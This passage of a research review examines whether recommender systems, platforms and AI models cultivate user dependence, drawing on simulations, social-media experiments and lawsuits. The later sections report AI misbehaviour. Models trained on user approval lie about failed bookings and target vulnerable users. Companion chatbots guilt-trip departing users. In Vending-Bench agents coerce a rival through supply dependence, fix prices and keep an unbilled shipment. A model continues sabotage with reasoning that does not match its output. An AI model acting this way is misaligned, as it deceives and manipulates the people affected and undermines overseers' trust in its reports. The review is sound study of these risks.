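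Kasirzadeh and Evans count a system as exploiting this effect when it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change users. This test is similar to the earlier one for by-products.

The polarising strategy earned surprisingly little more reward than a simple program that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source. Yet retraining repeatedly produced the polarising strategy. So training may not find a harmless strategy that does nearly as well, at least if the training method converges on the best strategy available.

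*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders. Its simulated users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to keep engaged. Both recommenders moved users away from their original tastes and toward a narrow range of tastes, but the far-sighted one did so more.

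Engagement alone would make this look like a success, because by then the users liked what they were getting. Carroll and his colleagues therefore also estimated how much the same users would have valued the chosen items if their tastes had never changed, or if their tastes had developed under random recommendations. They then trained new recommenders to score well on engagement and both of these estimates.

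| Recommender | Value to users as they became | Value by their original tastes | Value by tastes formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender had the highest engagement but gave users almost nothing they would originally have valued. Adding the penalty made it the best at serving their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was 30 percent of what the recommender achieved without the penalty, and a firm selling advertisements might consider that a large loss. They also chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and they warn that not every real setting will be like this.

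All three simulations are several years old and use tiny systems. They show that ordinary training methods can find and use a way to influence people if one exists, but they provide little evidence of how large that influence is in real services. They also leave out users who notice what is happening. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting. Under some conditions, these people prefer a system that adapts to them over one with a fixed policy, even though they consume less.

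More importantly for the question of dependence, these systems changed what users liked and which users stayed, but none of them made a rival service worse, cut a user off from her friends or let her forget how to do something. A change of taste can lower a, since a reader who stops liking novels gets less from the ones she owns, but it doesn't take the novels away. The simulated users in Kasirzadeh and Evans had no alternative to the recommender, and all of them stayed for all 30 recommendations.

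*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how a user's alternative to AI can change, which these simulations do not. In its model, people adjust how much they rely on AI according to how well they do with and without it, and their own skill changes with practice. Small initial differences in skill or reliance can lead to quite different long-run results. But the AI in this model isn't learning to cause these changes. Combining the two approaches would require a system that is rewarded for return visits, plans far enough ahead, and serves users whose skills fade.

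### When platforms compete for attention

A firm can also weaken its users' position by how it designs its service, without any machine learning. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models platforms that are free to use and earn money from the time people spend on them. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but once a user has joined, each extra minute there is worth more to her. She sees how addictive each platform is before choosing which ones to join, then divides a limited amount of time between them.

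In their numerical example, a user who spends time t on a platform with addictiveness d gets

1 − e^−(t − d)

and each unit of time costs her 0.5, because she could be doing something else. Solving this for two different limits on her time gives the following results.

| Time available | Addictiveness, one platform | User's payoff, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's payoff, two platforms |
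|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When a user has little time, competition makes her worse off. A single platform already gets all her time, so it has no reason to be addictive. Two platforms try to take time from each other, and each becomes more addictive until she would be just as happy without it. When she has more time, a single platform can keep her longer by being addictive, and it becomes more addictive until she gains nothing by joining. A second platform then protects her, because she can drop the worse one and use the other.

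Ichihashi and Kim show that adding enough platforms makes the user worse off, whatever the limit on her time, if the first moments on a new platform are valuable enough. The same happens if making themselves addictive costs platforms a lot. In that case, platforms would even earn more by agreeing to cap addictiveness, since much of their spending only shifts users' time from one platform to another.

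So a user can have several services to choose from and still lack a good alternative. If she has 0.5 units of time and neither of two platforms is addictive, she would still get 0.14 from one after dropping the other. If both are addictive, she would get 0.11. Each platform became addictive only to get more of her time, but this also made it a worse alternative to its rival, which does not benefit it.

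The model also has an effect closer to cultivating dependence. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that addictiveness can represent habit: the more addictive the platform, the more time a user later needs there to feel as satisfied as before. Someone who joins a platform with an addictiveness of 0.3 and then spends no time on it gets a payoff of −0.35, while someone who never joined gets 0. Joining makes her worse off without the platform, and the platform profits because she spends more time there to compensate. This is the only one of these models in which a firm gains by worsening its user's alternative to using it. Even here, she anticipates this effect when she decides whether to join, which real users often may not.

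In a newer model, from *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), each user has her own program that deals with competing platforms and records how credible each has been. Such a program could detect a decline that its user had got used to, if it acts in her interest and she isn't equally dependent on it.

### Changing the objective

The most direct remedy is to reward only the user's immediate response, so that the system gains nothing by influencing her later choices. But the short-sighted recommender in the simulation by Carroll and his colleagues also changed people's tastes, and the experiments with an outer layer showed how long-term incentives can return unnoticed. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) adds that recommenders focused on clicks and viewing time often reduce satisfaction, retention and trust in the long run, because they exploit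 passing impulses. It recommends counting future rewards instead, which would restore the incentive to influence later choices. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a compromise in which the part of the system that represents the user would not plan ahead, but the parts that serve other interests, such as those of content creators, would.

Everitt and his colleagues suggest that designers could also cut the path by training a separate model to predict what the user would have clicked on before the system influenced her, and rewarding the system according to that prediction. The system would then gain nothing by changing her. For the writing assistant, the reward would depend on how likely the student would be to return if she could still write as well as she did at the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such predictions go out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics on her own, a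 system that relies on her old tastes will keep showing her too little political content. Updating the prediction from her behaviour solves this, but the prediction then also reflects the system's influence on her.

A penalty on induced changes, like the one in the table, lets the system learn from real responses but discourages it from moving people too far. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns this into a rule that limits both the total change a system may cause in someone's preferences and the change in a single step. It measures both against what would have happened under a baseline policy, which is difficult to choose. Carroll and his colleagues use random recommendations as the baseline, and admit that their method will also penalise harmless changes. For example, a listener who discovers opera through a good recommendation has also moved away from the baseline. Krueger and his colleagues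 would rather remove the incentive to change people than give a system an incentive to keep them as they are, since good arguments and new evidence ought to change them.

A more basic problem with using such a penalty to prevent dependence is that it protects only the user's tastes. A service can leave those alone while making her address book impossible to export, or doing her work until she can no longer do it herself. The penalty would also have to cover a drop in the value of her alternatives, a, which requires a model of those alternatives. Even for tastes, the learned user model in Carroll and colleagues' simulation overrated the unpenalised far-sighted recommender, giving it a combined score of 8.91 when the true score was 6.33, though it still ranked the penalised version higher.

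Designers could instead ask users later whether they were glad of what the system did. This would detect cases where someone enjoys an evening on the service but regrets it the next morning. But the system's decisions can also influence that later judgement, and therefore its reward. Krueger and his colleagues point out that whenever training relies on human feedback, a system can improve its results by making people easier to satisfy. The same applies to chatbots trained on approval. If the shopkeeper decided that she had never enjoyed choosing her own stock, she would rate the baker highly. Someone who has forgotten what the alternatives were like may also sincerely endorse a service that she would once have found poor. Designers could avoid this by asking her before the service has had much influence, but she would then know less about what she is judging.

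The remaining proposal is to reward the system for the user's ability to manage without it. This is easy to specify in the return-visit example. Lowering a by 1 never adds more than 25 percentage points to the chance of a return, so a system that also loses a quarter of a point of reward for each unit a falls can't gain from lowering a. It can still gain by improving v.

Measuring a is much harder. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models people who learn far less from a task when AI helps them, and whose unused skills slowly decay. They may still do acceptable work in familiar conditions, so the loss shows only when conditions change. To measure it, a designer would have to take the assistant away now and then and set an unfamiliar task, which few paying customers would welcome. A system rewarded for the results would also have an incentive to coach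 people for the test. And some people don't want to keep the skill, as with the shopkeeper, who may have been right to stop baking.

*Brainrot* (2026) proposes training assistants to notice when someone relies on them too much and to suggest that she stop. According to the paper, these suggestions probably won't be enough, and time limits will most likely be needed too.

Changing how the firm earns money could also help. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a price unrelated to time spent have no reason to be addictive. But users in that model decide only once whether to join. A subscription service needs its users to renew, so it again has an interest in their return visits and therefore in how good their alternatives are.

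Time limits help even if the platforms' objective stays the same. In the example with two platforms, cutting the user's available time from 1 unit to 0.5 lowers addictiveness from 0.16 to 0.05 and raises her payoff from 0.07 to 0.11, because the platforms have less to gain by holding on to her. But a limit can be too strict. With a single platform and only 0.1 units of time, her payoff would be about 0.05, compared with 0.14 at 0.5 units, and the platform wouldn't be addictive in either case.

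## Do social media and recommender systems weaken users' alternatives in practice?

Heavy use alone isn't evidence about what alternatives a user has. A student may spend three hours a day on TikTok because she likes it better than anything else she could be doing, because she wishes she could stop but can't, or only because her friends are there.

It would be more telling if she kept using the app while wishing she used it less. A system rewarded for her time would then earn part of its reward from something other than her enjoyment. But to show that the app had damaged her alternatives, we would also need to find that it had made a day without it worse. Since other people could also cause this, we would need some link to what the company or its algorithm was optimizing for.

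### Use that people would rather cut

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tracked phone use among about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. They define digital addiction as a combination of habit, where using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, and poor self-control, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

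To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants a bonus for cutting down. It paid $50 for each hour by which a person reduced her average daily use over three weeks, or $2.50 for each hour of use she cut. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began.

| | Change in daily use in the bonus group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks between the announcement and the bonus | 5 minutes less |
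| Three weeks with the bonus | 56 minutes less |
| Next three weeks, with no bonus | 19 minutes less |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes less |

People kept using the apps less after they were no longer paid to, as we would expect if three weeks of restraint had weakened a habit. Most of the effect was gone within six weeks.

To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their own apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people in the group couldn't immediately override it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but they used the six apps 22 minutes less per day, a drop of 16 percent. More than three weeks after the last survey, 78 percent still had limits that would have reduced their earlier use. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which a person happy with her use would have no reason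 to do.

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use comes from a model fitted to these results. In the model, giving in to temptation today also strengthens tomorrow's habit, so removing the temptation would reduce use by an estimated 48 minutes a day in the long run, compared with the 22 minutes that the limits achieved. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price, although most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave a larger figure. The participants were also volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic.

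The same model helps explain what a habit does to a user's fallback. It represents the habit as a stock, s, which grows with use, x, and fades over time:

next period's s = ρ(s + x)

A number ρ between 0 and 1 determines how much carries over. The stock affects the user's wellbeing through two terms:

ζxs + φs

If ζ is positive, past use makes each further minute on the app more attractive. If she doesn't use the app, x is zero and only φs remains, so φ is the effect of past use on her life without the app. When φ is negative, each hour she spends on the app today makes a later day without it worse. When φ is zero, the habit is like a taste for olives, which makes olives more enjoyable but doesn't make a meal without them worse.

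The lasting effect of the bonus is evidence that ζ is positive, but we can infer little about φ from it, because a person who ignores the later effects of today's use will make the same choices whatever φ is. The participants came close to ignoring these effects. They predicted quite accurately how long the bonus would affect them, but in the weeks before it started they cut back by only 12 percent as much as the model predicts for people who fully consider their future habits. Their behaviour therefore shows that the apps had become more attractive relative to the alternatives, but not that the alternatives had become worse.

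At the start of the study, 41 percent of participants said they often or always had at least one of the experiences that the researchers associate with more severe addiction, such as withdrawal or relapse. Withdrawal makes going without the phone worse, which hints that the habit weakens users' alternatives. But these answers concern phones in general, and the study didn't compare participants with people who never acquired the habit.

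### Quitting alone and quitting together

Other people's use of an app can also worsen a user's alternatives to it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) measured this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *Product market traps in social media*. They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on losing the app for four weeks in different circumstances. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they might draw a random price and hold some participants to their choices.

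| Average user's price for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She quits and other students carry on | She must receive $55 | She must receive $47 |
| She quits and the researchers ask other participants to quit too | She must receive $39 | She must receive $37 |
| All participants on her campus quit, including her | She would pay $24 | She would pay $6 |

The first and last rows together show how a user's fallback changes when others have the app. The average TikTok user values four weeks with the app at $55 more than four weeks as the only one without it, but at $24 less than four weeks in which no participant has it. Being without TikTok is therefore worth $79 less to her when the others have it than when they don't. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

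This directly measures an alternative becoming worse, and it fits the reasons students gave for using the platforms. Among users who would prefer the platform not to exist, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for using it. Students who didn't use the platforms were affected too: 83 percent of those without TikTok and 56 percent of those without Instagram would have paid to have the other students quit.

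Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran the same experiment with map and navigation apps to check whether the result might come from a general dislike of technology companies or from the way they asked the questions. Students valued having those apps around, which makes both explanations less likely. The researchers also told participants truthfully that the shutdown would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at their university joined the study. Participants thought this about 45 percent likely for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform's existence.

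The share of users caught in such a trap is less certain. Among TikTok users, 60 percent put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46 percent put a negative value on having the app on campus, and 57 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Students may also care more than older adults about what their peers are doing.

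The alternative to using the app gets worse even if the company does nothing beyond offering it. Each student who joins makes staying away a little lonelier for the rest, much as each shop that left the wholesaler brought her delivery round closer to ending.

However, Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can add to the effect, and raise demand, by making life without its product worse. They note that TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X blocks them from reading full threads. They suggest that feeds and notifications may also favour posts that people would most fear missing, but their experiment didn't test this. Some of the researchers have founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

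They also mention companies that buy emerging competitors, which is the closest parallel here to paying off the wholesaler. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp but lost at trial.

### What happens when people leave

In the largest experiment of this kind, people who quit on their own felt slightly better, although these prices suggest they would feel worse. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They offered 27 percent of the users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one.

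An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the six-week Facebook group, compared with the one-week group. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes the project examined. By comparison, the average psychological treatment in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Exploratory analysis suggested larger benefits for Facebook users over 35 and female Instagram users under 25.

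The magazine Reason (2025) took this as little evidence that social media hurts its users. That is a fair reading of the average effect on someone who quits alone. But people who leave Instagram for six weeks still live among people who use it, and comparing the two groups would not reveal a harm that affects both equally. The price experiment suggests that the platform's existence makes both groups worse off.

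The small improvement in mood is still hard to reconcile with the $47 or $55 that students demanded for quitting. Part of the explanation may be that the deactivation study included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, which excluded those who would have lost the most by leaving. People may also overestimate how much they will miss an app, or care about party invitations that don't affect their average mood over a month. The World Happiness Report (2026) discusses a related puzzle, that users demand a significant sum to give up a platform but may pay little or nothing to use it, and speculates that some of them think they are wasting their time there.

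The records from participants' phones are more informative about their alternatives. People who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other phone apps, and people who left Facebook moved most of it. In *Digital Addiction*, however, there was no detectable move to other phone apps when the bonus rewarded people for cutting down on all six apps at once. Under the time limits, 12 of the 22 minutes saved went to other apps.

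The studies differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that the closest alternative to one social media app is usually another. A person can leave any one app without much trouble and spend the same time on others. Leaving them all may be harder, although the bonus group greatly reduced their use when they had a reason to, and their concentration improved slightly.

Meta employees were among the study's co-authors, though the academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. In its *Deactivation Experiment*, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, plans to reduce people's social media use for two weeks in 23 countries, with more than 8,000 participants. It will measure wellbeing, news knowledge, exposure to hostility and attitudes between groups. These outcomes won't directly show whether people's other options recover.

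### The ranking algorithm and the rest of the product

None of these experiments changes only the algorithm that decides which posts a person sees. Taking away the whole app also removes its design, its network of other users, its notifications and its business model.

Facebook's early expansion suggests that a social network can do harm without a ranked feed. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, who found that Facebook worsened college students' mental health as it arrived on campuses in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so a feed algorithm couldn't have caused the harm. Today's algorithms might add to such harm or reduce it.

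An experiment could isolate the effect of ranking by giving some users a chronological feed while keeping their app, friends and notifications the same. If those users then spent less time on the app, ranking must have made it more attractive, perhaps only by finding them better posts. To learn whether ranking had also weakened users' alternatives, researchers would need to take the app away from both this group and the users who had kept the ranked feed, then see which group found it harder to do without. They could also ask both groups how much they would need to be paid to quit.

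Lawsuits could provide another kind of evidence by making a company's internal documents public. A document recording a decision to make leaving harder would be evidence of intention, which no experiment on users can provide. Thousands of lawsuits in the United States accuse social media companies of designing their platforms to addict children, which the companies deny. A few of these are test cases to guide the others. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) and *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) report the main outcomes up to early November 2026.

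| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| K.G.M., a young woman, in Los Angeles | Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million |
| R.K.C., in Los Angeles | Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled. The plaintiff withdrew the claims against Meta, which paid no settlement |
| S.J. and K.D.B., two teenagers, in Los Angeles | All four companies settled, Snap last, on 2 November, two days before opening statements |
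| The first school district chosen for trial | All the companies settled |
| Attorneys general of nearly every state and territory against Meta | Meta settled in August, several days into the trial, and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers |

K.G.M.'s case is the only one in the table that reached a verdict, and that verdict is under appeal. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, challenging the jury's conclusion that the company designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

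*Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement with the states at $17.1 billion, while news reports put it at "up to" or "more than" $18 billion. The total includes $5 billion that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube.

A New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty in October. The jury in that case decided that Meta had deceived Facebook users about the privacy of their data and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The case doesn't bear on addictive design, and Meta plans to appeal.

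Even if the K.G.M. verdict survives, it won't show that an algorithm learned to damage users' alternatives. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be negligent without intending to make anyone dependent. S.J. and K.D.B. blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which designers could build into an app that showed every post in date order. Such features make it easier to carry on and may create a habit, but this isn't the same as making users' alternatives worse.

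The settlements establish no facts about how the platforms work. The Straits Times notes that settling early also spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents from becoming public. That makes business sense whether a company's documents are damning or merely embarrassing, so its willingness to settle is weak evidence of what they contain.

### Other reasons people stay

Enjoyment explains much of people's use of these platforms. In the model from *Digital Addiction*, about two-thirds of use would remain if self-control problems disappeared, and 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. In the campus experiment, 40 percent of TikTok users and 54 percent of Instagram users didn't put a negative value on the platform's existence. But enjoyment alone can't explain why people would give up money to keep a time limit, or pay to close down an app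 they open every day.

Ordinary habit can explain the lasting effect of the bonus. People also form lasting habits around crosswords and the morning paper without anyone designing them. The bonus experiment can't separate a habit that a company has deliberately strengthened from one that would have formed anyway. A better test would give people the same app with and without autoplay and compare how easily they cut down later.

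Neither habit nor poor self-control readily explains why quitting alone has such a different price from quitting together, because a student's own habits are the same in both cases and only the behaviour of the people around her changes. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, reports an argument by researchers at UNSW Business School in Australia that people stay because being off the network is even worse than being on it, not because they are addicted. The time-limit results suggest that this argument is too strong. A person can have trouble putting her phone down and also fear being left out, and a platform that measures its success by the time she spends on it gains from both.

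That gain is the best evidence of an optimizer exploiting weak alternatives. A system rewarded for time spent gets the same reward for a minute the user regrets as for one she enjoys. If the 31 percent estimate is roughly right, nearly a third of its reward comes from use that better self-control would eliminate, and some of the rest comes from people who would prefer that nobody had the app. But these experiments don't show whether a ranking algorithm has learned to target such users or is just rewarded for their time along with everyone else's.

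There is less evidence that optimizers make users' alternatives worse. The $79 and $53 differences are large, but they could arise just from other students joining. Restrictions such as hidden comments show that companies sometimes make staying away less pleasant, but none of these studies measured by how much. Showing that a learning system is responsible would require finding, for example, that it sends more news of friends' activities to people who have started to drift away, and that this news makes it harder for them to leave. A platform could test this with its own data.

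## What have language models done with users and with business rivals?

Researchers who work with language models sometimes choose the training reward themselves, and they can read every message the model writes afterwards. This makes it easier to separate behaviour that training produced from the ordinary reliance people develop on a useful program. With social media feeds, outsiders rarely know exactly what the company trains the feed to maximise.

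### Chatbots trained for engagement or approval

An early case is Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used records of past chats to train a scoring model that estimated how well a reply would keep a user talking. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent. With GPT-J, a small language model, retention rose by more than 30 percent.

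So a company was already selecting a chatbot's replies for engagement in 2023. The figures don't show how those replies lengthened conversations. A funnier character could do it by making the app more valuable to the user, and a character who sulks when the user wants to go to bed could do it by making going to bed less appealing. The scoring model judged replies only by what happened in the chat, so it gave no direct incentive for replies that would leave someone with fewer friends next year. Choosing between versions of the chatbot by retention could still create such an incentive, as the outer layer did in Krueger and his colleagues' experiments.

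In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from simulated users, which were other language models that rated the replies. An assistant that handled bookings learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. A therapy-style chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who welcomed the encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to such tactics, the model learned to recognise them and treated everyone else properly. This resembles a firm that exploits unwary suppliers and reassures the rest, and it makes the behaviour hard to catch in a random sample of conversations. Filtering the training data with a second model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

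The researchers set the reward and watched the behaviour develop, so this is good evidence of a trained incentive to manipulate users, but not of an incentive to make them dependent. A user who turns up at a restaurant without a booking is worse off, but the assistant earned its reward from her earlier approval. Her wasted journey added nothing to that reward, so by the causal test of incentives the harm was a by-product.

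Goodbyes show the user's alternative more directly, because at that moment it is to stop chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on the six most downloaded companion apps. In 37 percent of them, the chatbot replied with one of six tactics, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something she would miss, or writing as though she needed permission to leave. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment.

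A guilt-laden reply makes leaving less pleasant without improving the conversation, so it lowers the user's fallback for a few minutes. But it may reduce later visits, since the same researchers found that manipulative replies made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. Such replies would therefore most benefit a system that counted only tonight's messages, whereas in the earlier example of a news service that removed its links to other sites, only a system that counted future visits gained from the damage.

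De Freitas and his co-authors recorded what the apps sent, but that record can't establish why the apps sent it. The replies may come from training on engagement, but a designer could also have written a clingy character, or the model could have picked up the style from fiction. One of the six apps, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used these tactics, so companion chatbots don't have to use them.

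### Dependence in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, a general-purpose assistant from the AI company Anthropic, which employed two of the four authors. To protect users' privacy, software rated and summarised the conversations. It searched for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over either moral judgments or decisions that ought to reflect her own values.

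The most common severe problem, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, which Sharma and colleagues count as a risk factor rather than a harm. The problems were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. If severe distortion occurred at a rate just under one in 1,000, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 100,000 such cases daily.

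In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending. According to a software-generated summary, people copied these with few changes and came straight back for the next instruction "without developing independent communication capacity". Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, writing things like "it wasn't me".

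This looks like dependence, but nobody measured how well these people could write such messages before they began using the assistant or after they stopped. The overall rates also don't measure what a person would lose without it.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a harm, and give the example of a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Their definition would cover a man whom Claude had encouraged in a conspiracy theory, even if he never opened the app again, but it might not cover a programmer who had forgotten how to find her own mistakes.

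Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A system trained on these ratings would therefore receive slightly more reward for steering towards such conversations. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. Although its developers built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. They suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, but also that people may simply like to defer.

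None of this shows that Claude learned to seek dependent users. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed over the same period, or users may have come to trust AI more.

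| Study | Reward | Did training cause the behaviour? | Did users' alternatives get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Longer conversations | Selecting replies by this reward raised engagement | Not measured |
| Williams and colleagues | Approval from simulated users | Yes | Not measured |
| De Freitas and co-authors | Unknown | Not tested | Leaving probably felt worse for a moment |
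| Sharma and colleagues | Not isolated | Not tested | Some users relied on scripts, but their skills were not measured |

### Memory that stays behind

A chatbot can also keep users by remembering them. After a year it may have stored a user's job, her children's names, how she likes her emails written and the treatments she has tried for back pain. If she moves to another provider, she has to explain it all again and put up with worse answers in the meantime. This switching cost grows as she tells the chatbot more.

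Suppose two assistants are each worth $20 a month to a new user, and a year of memory raises the value of the one she chooses to $28. If she can't take the memory with her, her provider can charge up to $8 a month more than its rival before she leaves. If she could take it and the rival could use three-quarters of it, the rival's assistant would be worth $26 to her, and her provider could charge only $2 more. Competition may return some of the extra charge to her in advance through a cheap or free first year, as with the baker's shelves.

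Memory by itself works like better bread. It makes her depend more on her provider without worsening her fallback, since the rival's assistant is still worth $20 to her. Her fallback gets worse if she stops taking her own notes because the assistant keeps them for her. A provider that could easily offer an export, but withholds it because she would then be free to leave, is cultivating her dependence, like the baker who says nothing about the rusting oven.

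Article 20 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to move personal data they have provided to a service. Regulators don't extend that right to what the service has inferred from the data, and those inferences may be much of what makes an assistant they have used for a long time better than a new one.

A provider can benefit from all this without training a model to exploit it. The model would share the incentive if it were rewarded when users returned and could decide what to store. It would then gain by storing what it knows about the user in a form no rival could use. The chatbot studies described above didn't test for this.

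### A competitor turned into a customer

Evidence about rivals comes mostly from a simulated business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. The tasks include ordering stock, setting prices, bargaining with suppliers and paying daily fees, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

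Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reproduces the Arena's instructions, which direct each model to outperform the others and to maximise its profits relative to theirs. After a year, only the most profitable agents may continue, and the rest face shutdown.

Andon Labs put an earlier version of Mythos Preview into the Arena against two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos version turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to dictate its prices by threatening to cut off its supplies. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that a supplier hadn't billed it for. Neither older model did these things. Anthropic doesn't report how often the threat occurred or whether the competitor obeyed.

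It is as if the baker sold flour to the only other bakery, then threatened to stop unless it raised its bread prices. Even if he made nothing on the flour, he would gain the customers who found the other bakery too expensive.

The competitor could presumably have found another supplier, so its outside option may have been quite good. But its disagreement payoff, what it would earn while waiting for the new supplier to deliver, was low. Suppose its machine earns $60 a day and a new supplier needs three days to deliver. If the machine is nearly empty, a cut-off costs $180, and the competitor should accept any pricing demand that costs less than that, unless it expects more demands to follow. Three days of spare stock would remove most of the threat. A reseller can therefore gain power over a customer without driving any supplier out of business, if the customer stops keeping a reserve.

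In making the threat, the agent used power it already had, which is how Lawler described threats to leave. It had cultivated that power earlier, when the competitor came to rely on one source. This remains the clearest reported case of an AI agent doing what the baker did to the shopkeeper.

### The models that followed

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, still fixed prices with competitors, though less often than recent Claude models. Andon Labs found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking conduct, including the use of supplies to control a rival's prices.

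Better values might explain this, but Opus 4.8 may also have played worse. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It also ran its own machine half empty, which left it badly placed to become anyone's wholesaler. When it refused to do something unethical, its written reasoning tended to concern possible punishment. It also threatened a competitor with a price war, pointing out that its side had "far deeper reserves", which is a form of coercion that doesn't create dependence.

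Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) describes another plan to create dependence, in which Claude Fable 5 would make a competitor its wholesale customer and dictate the competitor's prices. The model wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

This is unusually direct evidence of an intention. In its reasoning, the model treats the competitor's dependence as part of the purpose of the deal, whereas the offer of cheap cola would have looked innocent from outside. But written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of what produces a model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that when outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview continue work that already contained sabotage of safety research, it sometimes continued the sabotage, and in 65 percent of those cases its output didn't match its reasoning. Andon Labs describes the Fable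 5 passage as a plan in one instance, which is less than the threat in April.

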